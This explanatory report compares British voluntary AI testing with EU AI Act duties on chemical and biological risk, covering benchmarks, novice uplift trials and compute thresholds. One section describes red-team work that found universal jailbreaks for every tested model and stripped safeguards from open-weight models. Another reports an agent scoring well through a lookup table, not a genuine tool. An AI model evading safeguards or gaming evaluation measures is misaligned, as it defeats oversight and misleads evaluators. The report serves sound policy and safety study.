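# British voluntary testing and EU legal obligations for AI-enabled biological and chemical risk

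## What are the British and EU approaches, and what do they try to find out?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They can write software, summarise documents and answer scientific questions, including questions about viruses, toxins and hazardous chemicals. Those answers are useful in medicine and research, but a model that can guide a student through an unfamiliar experiment might also guide someone who wants a weapon. Few people have the skills to make a chemical or biological weapon, and governments worry that AI models will make some of those skills available to anyone with an account. Officials usually treat this risk as part of CBRN, short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk.

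Developers test their own models for such risks, but governments have two reasons to check as well. First, a company selling a product has an interest in a reassuring result. As Rishi Sunak, prime minister when Britain set up its testing institute, said in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework." Second, governments know things about weapons, and about the people who try to get them, that companies do not.

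Britain created a state institute that tests AI models when their developers agree to share them. The EU passed a law that requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of their most capable models, and gave a regulator the job of checking that they comply.

### Knowledge, uplift, safeguards and likelihood

Someone who calls a model dangerous in biology may mean that it contains a lot of biological knowledge, that it helps people do laboratory work, that its safeguards are weak, or that an attack has become likely. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

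Knowledge is the easiest to measure. A tester asks the model a set of questions, marks the answers and compares the score with that of human experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the leading models already beat experts on several such benchmarks, including some on planning experiments and working out why they failed. A high score shows that a model can answer well-formed questions, but not whether a beginner would know what to ask, notice a wrong answer or be able to do the work by hand.

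Uplift is how much better people perform a task with a model than with other resources, such as the internet alone. Measuring it requires human participants and a control group, so uplift studies are slow, expensive and few. Two appeared in February 2026, and their results seem at first to conflict.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They worked on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, novices with models did better than experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' capabilities.

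Hong and colleagues tested this question in a real laboratory. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt, without guidance, five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. A random half could use the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the rest could use only the internet. The main measure was how many people finished the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

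This result shows no uplift, but it is fairly weak evidence against it, because a trial with only nine successes in all could hardly have detected a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model after the fact. They estimated that access to AI multiplied a novice's chance of finishing the core tasks by about 1.3, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. Since 6.6% of the internet group finished, this would mean that roughly 9% of novices with AI would finish, with a range of about 5% to 15%. Novices with AI also tended to get further before they stopped, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked.

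The difference in tasks helps reconcile the two studies. Zhang's participants worked at a computer, where getting a correct answer from the model was most of the task. Hong's participants had to handle equipment, choose materials and keep a procedure going over days. They rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, those with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that they were missing out. So in the summer of 2025 there was a real gap between knowing how to do the work and being able to do it. The size of that gap now is harder to judge because much stronger models have replaced the ones in the trial, whose result doesn't show the most a novice could do with a model from late 2026.

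The laboratory trial also shows why safeguards need to be assessed separately. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse, filtering what goes in and out, and watching accounts for suspicious use. Hong and colleagues switched off the models' safety filters, so their result concerns how much the models could help a novice. An ordinary customer might have been refused. To test safeguards, a "red team" tries to get forbidden answers out of the model and records whether it succeeds and how much effort that takes. The New York Times reports that AISI, the British institute, has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested. Such findings have to be read together with findings about the model's capabilities, because weak safeguards are of little concern if the model cannot provide useful help. A very capable model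 with good safeguards may be safer than a moderately capable open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because the developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor how people use it.

Testing a model cannot establish how likely an attack is, because that depends on who wants to carry one out, what money and materials they have, and whether the police or the intelligence services notice them first. A fourfold gain in accuracy on a problem set therefore does not mean that an attack is four times as likely. There is little public evidence about the likelihood of an attack. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in October 2026 that his officers had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods. According to Constantin (2026), in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*, the misuse that worries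 him most, a change in what is possible with biological weapons, has not happened yet. Constantin also cites Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, who is more immediately concerned about states and well-resourced groups. In her view, AI amplifies the expertise that such groups already have, while know-how, materials, equipment and delivery remain large barriers for everyone else. If she is right, experiments with novices measure the less urgent part of the problem.

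### A state institute and a law

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has about 100 staff from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The New York Times reports that the government has put £360 million into it, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive about $10 million this year. Its remit covers cyber attacks, criminal misuse and autonomous AI systems as well as chemical and biological risks. Developers give AISI access to their models by agreement, in some cases before release. AISI's specialists then examine what the models can do and try to break their safeguards. They report their findings to the developer, which can fix the weaknesses. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) adds that the findings also inform the institute's dealings with national security partners and other governments.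 AISI cannot order a company to hand over a model, change it or hold it back, and its researchers do not learn how companies train their top models.

The EU's AI Act binds any company offering AI on the European market, wherever its headquarters. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model, which the Act defines as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, must document certain information about it. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them for systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to models of that class, and deal with the risks they find. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives CBRN incidents as one example, alongside cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model and threats to people's fundamental rights. The AI Office, a part of the Commission,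 supervises providers and can run its own evaluations. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate from Oxford, advise the Office, and whistleblowers can contact it through a confidential channel.

"Voluntary Britain, binding Europe" is a fair first approximation of all this. It misleads in two places.

The EU's duties are binding, but the Act states them in general terms and does not spell out what an adequate biological test looks like. Much of that detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, and no company has to sign it. A provider that follows the Code can use it to show that it meets the Act's duties, among other things by sending the AI Office a Model Report on the model's systemic risks, tests and safeguards. A provider that stays out remains under the same law and has to prove compliance in some other way. Most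 of the leading developers have chosen the Code, so in practice a voluntary document carries a good deal of the weight of a compulsory regime. (The Commission has a second code of practice, on labelling AI-generated content, with more than 180 signatories. It has nothing to do with weapons.)

The British institute's testing is voluntary, but the institute works closely with the government's defence science agencies and with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Adam Beaumont, the institute's interim director in the spring of 2026, had been a top AI officer at GCHQ. When the institute changed its name in 2025, its chair, Ian Hogarth, spoke of a "deepening partnership with the national security community", Security Matters reported. In October 2026 MI5 opened an AI Threat Assessment Centre to "separate the bluster from the realities", in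 McCallum's words. The centre draws on AISI's experts.

This matters most for estimating likelihood, because a British official can, at least in principle, compare a test result with intelligence about who is trying to do what. In the EU, national security remains the responsibility of the member states, and the AI Office has no comparable intelligence service alongside it. The British arrangement is less open, since AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. It also gives AISI no legal power over developers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that as long as cooperation is voluntary, a developer can release a model AISI has never seen, keep quiet about an incident, or change nothing when AISI judges a model to be less safe than the developer does.

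### Dates, and AISI's place in government

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Rishi Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute at a summit at Bletchley Park |
| August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
| July 2025 | The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice appears |
| August 2025 | The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply |
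| July 2026 | The British government announces the end of its science department and AISI's move to the Cabinet Office |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office gains the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models |

Developers had duties under EU law for a year before the AI Office could enforce them. Its enforcement record covers only four months.

Until the summer of 2026, AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. On 21 July the government announced that it would scrap that department and divide up its functions, as MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported the same afternoon. The UK government's fact sheet on the changes, *Machinery of Government changes*, assigns AISI to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister. Two days after the fact sheet, a government press release,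 *AI to power change at the heart of government*, placed AISI more precisely in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which brings together the prime minister's staff, core Cabinet Office functions and a new AI Taskforce. The two descriptions are compatible. When AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on AISI's website at the end of November, the page's footer still placed the institute in the old department. The footer looks outdated, because the Cabinet Office has been issuing AISI's announcements since September.

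The move brought AISI formally closer to the prime minister, whom it could already reach in other ways. Until the end of September 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The directors' letter, a warning that AI capabilities could outrun the ability to control them, reached the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November. He read parts of it aloud to a committee of MPs the next day, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Few regulators get that kind of attention from a prime minister. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which proposed the AI Act. It has less direct access to the heads of national governments, but it has legal powers that AISI lacks.

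### What the comparison has to settle

AISI's specialists work directly on the models, but only on those that developers share. The AI Office can demand documents from every provider of a general-purpose model on the European market, but the providers write most of those documents themselves. It is not obvious which approach gives a government better information, and the answer may differ for knowledge, uplift and safeguards.

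Another question is which approach constrains developers more. EU obligations are legally binding, which suggests that the EU approach does. But a developer may also fix a model because AISI has privately shown it a weakness, and a legal duty may change less than it seems to if a company can meet it with a well-drafted report.

The last is which trade-offs advisers on each side would accept. In Britain, the choice is between legal powers and the goodwill that AISI's access now depends on. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants both. It asks the government to protect voluntary cooperation, and it lists the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten critical gaps. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has promised to legislate "wherever necessary", in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), but Britain still has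 no law on frontier AI. The EU already has a law, and European advisers disagree over whether it requires too little of developers or burdens them too much.

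## How does the UK AI Security Institute test for chemical and biological capability?

Most of the public evidence on AISI's chemical and biological testing comes from its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The report covers two years of tests on more than 30 models, the newest from October 2025. It shows general trends but does not name the models or their developers, so readers cannot look up how a particular model performed. AISI also withholds the details of its most sensitive tests to prevent misuse.

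AISI's tests range from simple question sets, which a computer gives to a model and marks, to more realistic studies in which people with little or no training try to do laboratory work with a model's help. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends asking what any such test measured and which claims that supports. AISI's simpler tests often support narrower claims than the headline results suggest.

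### Exam questions and troubleshooting

AISI has two private question sets, one in chemistry and one in biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. They cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general subject knowledge. People with PhDs in relevant fields answered the same questions to provide a baseline. The baseline group also included what AISI calls equivalent professionals, such as people with at least four years in biosecurity policy, so not everyone in it was a working laboratory scientist.

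Some questions describe an experiment that has gone wrong and ask for advice. AISI reports scores on these troubleshooting questions separately. Another test uses questions worded as a beginner would ask them and adds photographs, for instance of a dish of bacteria or an instrument reading.

| Test | Expert score | Best models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | Up to 60% above the experts (40% below them in 2022) |
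| Chemistry questions | 48% | Behind biology, but catching up quickly |
| Biology troubleshooting | 44% | Almost 90% above the experts |
| Chemistry troubleshooting | 38% | No separate figure |
| Troubleshooting from photographs (three tasks) | 42%, 48% and 64% | Above the experts for the first time in mid-2025 |

The models' figures are relative to the experts' scores, so a score 60% above 38% is about 61%, and one almost 90% above 44% is about 84%. Models first beat the experts on the biology questions in early 2024 and on troubleshooting in mid-2024. AISI published its first technical post on such tests in May 2024, when expert-level answers were still new. That post's results are now mainly of historical interest.

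A model that scores 61% still loses about four marks in ten. Other AI models do the marking, which adds some uncertainty, and AISI describes checking these automatic markers as a significant part of its current work.

A model that scores very well on troubleshooting questions may still give novices little help in the laboratory. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. That summer, o3 was among the models Hong and colleagues gave novices in their laboratory trial, which found no significant uplift.

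### Design tasks and written protocols

AISI tests agents, which are AI models that can use tools and work through a task in several steps. It gives them web search and biological software and asks them to design plasmids, circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering. In the easier version, the agent receives database references for the sequences it needs. In the harder one, it has to work out which sequences to look for. By 2025, models could find the sequences even from general instructions, but they still struggled to complete a design, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order. AISI thinks such help might cut the work from weeks to days. It reports no human score for comparison. The agent produces only a text file, so the test doesn't show that the DNA would function or that the user could obtain it.

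In October 2026 AISI and SecureBio, an American biosecurity non-profit, published a more demanding test of agents. It involves biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design molecules. Some developers keep the code of these tools private, partly to prevent misuse. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a general-purpose coding agent could rebuild a tool from its published description. The four agents had the original training data and 12 hours on a single graphics processor, without internet access. In half of the attempts the agent could read the whole paper about the tool, and in the other half only the abstract. A score of 100% means that the copy did as well as the original tool on the main measure.

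The simplest of the three tools was a molecule-design program whose code is not public. All four agents matched it, with average scores between 99% and 102%, and needed only the paper's abstract to do so. The second was ProteinMPNN, a well-known tool that designs protein sequences to fit a given shape. Given the full paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5% and Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, averaged 92%. Attempts cost an average of about $13 for the first tool and $19 for the second.

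No agent clearly rebuilt the third and most complex tool, RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored around 100%, but it had built a lookup table of known structures instead of a tool that generates new ones. Claude Opus 5's best attempts scored about 60%, and their structures lacked a feature found in nearly all of the original tool's output.

Scores above 100% don't mean that the agents built better tools. Muthupandiyan and colleagues explain that the agents optimised for one measure, which the original developers had no reason to do. The agents may also have remembered the two public tools from their training. This is less likely for the private tool, because its code was never public, but that tool was also the easiest of the three, so its scores showed little difference between the agents. The strongest model the researchers tried, Claude Fable 5, refused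 the task, so the results may understate what agents could do in October 2026.

To test whether a model can write protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for experiments, AISI asks it for one for a biological procedure with both peaceful and harmful uses. Automatic markers grade the text from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means that at least one essential component is missing. AISI had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory to check the grades. The first models to write feasible protocols appeared in late 2024. By the end of 2025, models did so consistently and in seconds, while a human expert needs several hours.

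This test is more convincing than the exam questions because it includes a laboratory check, although AISI tried out only selected protocols and does not say how many. The laboratory check tested the instructions, and AISI uses separate studies with human participants to test whether a beginner could follow them.

### AISI's studies of novices

In one study, people without a scientific background wrote protocols for viral recovery, the production of live virus from genetic material. Some had access to a frontier model and the rest had only the internet. The group with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

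An odds ratio of 4.7 means roughly "almost five times likelier" only if success was rare, because odds are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. If 5% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, the ratio implies that about 20% of the group with a model did, which is four times the share. If 20% of the internet group succeeded, the figure for the other group is 54%, less than three times the share. If half of the internet group succeeded, it is 82%. AISI gives neither the percentages nor the number of participants. By the standard formula for an odds ratio, however, an interval as narrow as the one it reports requires at least 260 independent protocols, so the study was probably fairly large.

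This is good evidence that models help beginners produce a workable document, but it is less clear how much the beginners contributed. Models could already write feasible protocols by themselves, so a participant could have done well by asking for one and handing it in. That would still be worrying, but it would add little to the findings from the test without human participants.

AISI has published much less evidence from laboratory work. It reports that in its internal studies novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have access to a model, and that those who interacted with the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates, no number of participants and no result for a group without a model. Readers therefore cannot work out the uplift, because some novices would have succeeded anyway. The link between use and success is also hard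 to interpret, because participants who work hard or get further in the experiment have more to ask about, and may have succeeded with less help. AISI said in December 2025 that it hoped to publish more of these results.

### The Active Site trial

The best public figures on laboratory work come from the trial by Hong and colleagues. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it with funding from Sentinel Bio, a charity, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Participants worked with a harmless virus that scientists use to carry genes into cells.

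Four of 77 novices with AI models succeeded at the core tasks, compared with five of 76 without. The success rate in the AI group was therefore 0.79 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). On this measure alone, the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter of the rate without them or raised it to more than two and a half times that rate.

The result is so imprecise because the tasks were harder than expected. When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. In a parallel survey, subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, expected 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

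The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports that the forecasters would expect a human-caused outbreak to be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. Although this is only their judgement, it suggests that even people who take uplift seriously don't expect risk to rise in proportion to it.

One core task, keeping human cells alive and growing, had enough successes for a useful comparison. In the AI group 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (p = 0.025). I would put less weight on this comparison because it leaves out those who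 gave up and is one of several the researchers made.

For all participants, the difference on the cell task corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.8, compared with 4.7 in AISI's protocol study. The difference between desk work and bench work probably explains much of this gap too.

Zhang's computer-based study fits this pattern, although its figure of 4.16 is also an odds ratio. AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high.

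The type of task can't be the whole explanation, though. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes two studies that also used tasks on paper or on screen. An OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants found at most a mild and non-significant benefit from GPT-4, and an exercise by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI. Both studies used much weaker models, so the date of a study matters as well as its design.

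AISI and Active Site seem to disagree about whether people who use a model more do better. In Active Site's AI group, heavier use did not clearly predict success on the cell task (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73). That interval is consistent with the kind of relationship AISI describes, but AISI has published no figure to compare with it.

#### Were the novices clumsy, or were the models wrong?

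A common explanation for Active Site's result is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing laboratory work and can't easily get from text. If this was the main obstacle, better models would not help much.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) tested that explanation against the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The reanalysis, by SecureBio and RAND, focuses on a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer and then join them in the laboratory. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had requested the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, so it looked as if most had failed at the laboratory step.

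However, the notebooks show that many participants requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate at the bench from 21% to 41%. The conversations also show that the models often gave incorrect advice on this step, which required no manual skill.

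The 29 may have been more careful or able than the rest, so 41% is probably too high for novices in general, and Rodriguez and colleagues present it as an upper figure. They also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. To the extent that bad advice held the novices back in 2025, a repeat of the trial with current models should therefore find more uplift. How much more is unknown, because the bench work remains difficult even for people who have the right plan.

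Other SecureBio scientists go further. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals rely too much on would-be attackers being inexperienced. They base this on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not on a controlled experiment. Active Site's data partly support them. More than half of the novices with only the internet learned to keep cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher, but nearly everyone failed the later tasks.

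### How much can a small trial show?

As an invented example, suppose a laboratory recruits 80 novices for a task and gives a random half of them an AI model as well as the internet. After some weeks, 8 of the 40 people with only the internet (20%) have completed the task, compared with 14 of the 40 with a model (35%). This suggests that AI raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, or by three quarters.

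Chance alone could have produced much of that difference. The standard error of each group's success rate *p* depends on the number of people *n*, and the two combine as follows:

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 40 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 40) ≈ 0.098

The 95% confidence interval is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 times this number, which is 15 ± 19 points, or −4 to +34 points. As a ratio, the uplift is 1.75, with an interval from about 0.8 to 3.7. The trial is therefore consistent with a model that slightly lowers a novice's chance of success and with one that more than triples it. A government might ignore the first model but want to stop the release of the second.

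If two more people in the internet group had succeeded and two fewer in the AI group, the rates would have been 25% and 30%, and the laboratory would probably have announced that it found no meaningful uplift. If the true rates are 20% and 35%, a trial of this size would reach statistical significance only about a third of the time. To narrow the margin of error from 19 points to 5, the laboratory would need around 600 people in each group. No published laboratory trial comes close to that size. Active Site's, with 153 people in total, was the largest of its kind when it appeared. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an earlier, small pilot in which people with no laboratory experience used OpenAI's o1.

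Researchers can learn more from a small trial if they record partial progress and combine the results of several tasks, as Hong and colleagues did. Their pooled model predicts an uplift of 1.42 (range 0.74 to 2.62) for a typical task of this kind, including tasks they did not test. That prediction depends on assumptions about how similar the tasks are.

Even a larger trial would underestimate uplift if the group without AI used it anyway. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such studies, warns that this may happen. Search engines now include AI answers, websites contain AI-written text, and participants can open a chatbot at home. Active Site blocked AI tools on participants' devices and on the network. Four of the 76 people in its internet group still reported using AI, although excluding them did not change the conclusions. AISI has not published comparable details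 for its protocol study.

### What appeared in 2026

Since the Trends Report, AISI has published little about how far frontier models could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. By the end of October 2026, its blog had two posts from that year labelled "Chem-Bio", both dated 26 October. One was about the rebuilding of biological design tools, and the other was about whether removing data from the training of open-weight protein models makes them safer. In the same period, AISI published evaluations of the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, but the blog lists no chemical or biological evaluation of any of them.

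AISI's chemical and biological team still shares its test findings directly with companies and governments, according to the institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). There is good reason to keep some of these findings secret, since a detailed account of what a model does well could help an attacker choose one. Success rates and participant numbers would be much less sensitive, and without them outsiders have to take the institute's conclusions on trust. AISI's testing may also have gaps. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from British testing before its release.

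System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, fill part of the gap. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) states that the company treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" in biological and chemical risk. The card mentions AISI in three headings, on alignment, on how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning, and on safeguards, but not in the heading on biological and chemical capability.

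Anthropic's June card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share an underlying model, gives more detail on the company's own tests. Anthropic could not say with confidence whether the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, so it applied the safeguards it would use if the answer were yes. It concluded that the model can't yet replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Chemical experts who probed the model rated its help at or near the level of a specialist, but also found arithmetic errors, inconsistent estimates and overly optimistic plans.

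These expert opinions are useful, but the trials behind them were very small. One involved five teams of three people. Another compared seven PhD chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet, which is a very weak control group. Even if each chemist with only the internet had a 60% chance of succeeding at a task, all three would fail about one time in sixteen, and the model would then look indispensable.

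Some developers draw firmer conclusions from equally weak evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a trial of whether a new model, Beam, helps novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3 does. An expert graded each plan against 14 criteria. The difference was not statistically significant, the sample was small and one result was an outlier. The developer nevertheless concluded that neither model gives novices material help. That conclusion would have required a large enough comparison group with internet access but neither model, because comparing two models can show only whether one helps more than the other.

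The public evidence is even weaker for chemistry. AISI has published scores on its chemistry questions, but its figures on protocols and uplift concern biology, as do the Active Site trial and Zhang's study. Anthropic's seven chemists and their three colleagues are among the few participants in any published comparison on chemical weapons.

### How long do safeguards hold?

The results so far mostly concern what models can do when safeguards don't block them. When AISI tests the safeguards themselves, its specialists look for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. To test OpenAI's biological safeguards, AISI brought together experts in attacking AI systems and experts in biosecurity. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with some protections removed.

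By December 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, it obtained answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. But the effort required rose between two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. For requests about biological misuse, AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier model and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to jailbreak the later one. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

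The comparison shows that developers can make jailbreaks much harder to find. It is weaker evidence that they generally have done so, because it involves only two models and AISI found very large differences between models released at about the same time. Simple, widely available methods worked on some recent models. AISI usually found it much easier to get forbidden answers on subjects other than biological misuse, which is among the best-defended categories. The safeguards on open-weight models failed quickly, since anyone who downloads such a model can remove them.

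AISI found almost no sign that safeguards improve automatically as models become more capable. In data from a public competition covering many kinds of harmful request, a model's general capability explained about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort developers put into their defences.

AISI has not published updates to the 10-minute and seven-hour figures. In February 2026 it announced an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems. Hours of expert work are a less useful measure once software can do part of the searching. Developers have automated the search too. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The company's system card describes AISI's own tests of the model's safeguards in no more than a page.

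SecureBio tested the same model before its release using a simpler measure, the share of high-risk biology questions it refuses. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of them, while the best models refuse more than 90%. It answered 99% of the harmless questions correctly. The refusal rate measures how a model responds to direct requests, while AISI's times measure how long it resists an expert trying to break its safeguards, so a model could do well on either test and badly on the other.

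## What does EU law require of developers on chemical and biological risk?

Articles 51 to 56 of the AI Act, which cover general-purpose models, require providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks" but do not mention chemical or biological weapons. Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as examples, including the ways AI could lower the barriers to developing, acquiring or using weapons. Courts can use a recital to interpret the law, but it creates no duty of its own.

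The practical instructions are in the Code of Practice, which has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) turned the Act's general duties into ten commitments. They were independent experts the Commission appointed to lead the drafting.

### Which models does the law cover?

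The Act defines general-purpose models broadly, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb based on training compute, the number of arithmetic steps (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. The Commission will usually regard a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can do only one narrow task does not count, whatever its size. The guidelines give the modelling of weather or physical systems as an example, and the same reasoning would exclude many biological design tools.

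The duties on CBRN risk apply to a much smaller group, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model belongs to this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the first threshold. The Commission can change the figure, but the July 2026 amendments to the Act left it unchanged.

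Suppose that a company plans a large language model called Heron. It will have 300 billion parameters, and the company will train it on 12 trillion tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. For many models of this type, the Commission accepts a simple approximation of the training compute *C*, in which *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × P × D = 6 × (300 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

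The 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter when the model predicts a token and four more when training adjusts the parameters. Heron will use about twice the threshold amount. The Commission allows an error of 30% either way, so the true figure could be between about 1.5 and 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is still above the threshold.

A provider can also calculate the total number of operations from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the chips achieve. In one of the Commission's examples, an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and achieves half of it. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 23 days.

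The total must include fine-tuning and the generation of any private synthetic training data. It can leave out safety tests and the training of a larger "parent" model from which the provider distils a smaller one. A distilled model could therefore have much of its parent's knowledge of biology and still stay below the threshold.

Training compute measures the size of a training run, not what the model can do in chemistry or biology. The Commission can therefore also designate a model below the threshold if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The criteria in Springlex's *Annex XIII* include the model's benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. They mention biological sequences as an example of a type of input or output,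 but none directly addresses whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

The Code's chairs wrote that they had assumed the group would include about 5 to 15 providers, in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years unless the Commission adjusted it.

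Some providers whose models pass the threshold have more time to comply, and others may not be covered by the rules. Wilson Sonsini, an American law firm, notes that providers of models released before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027. The duties apply only if a provider places its model on the EU market. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* found it unclear whether the Act applied to the model.

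Someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The Commission's rule of thumb is that the modification must use more than a third of the original training compute. For Heron, that would be about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far more than it takes to remove the refusals from a downloaded model.

### How does a provider notify the Commission?

The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives Heron's provider two weeks to notify the Commission, counted from when the model passes the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP or the provider learns that it will. Because companies plan their computing budgets in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before the main training run starts. Heron would pass the threshold after about 5.6 trillion tokens, less than halfway through its training, but the Commission should know about it before training begins. The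 notification, made before there are any biological test results to report, has to give the estimated compute and explain how the provider calculated it.

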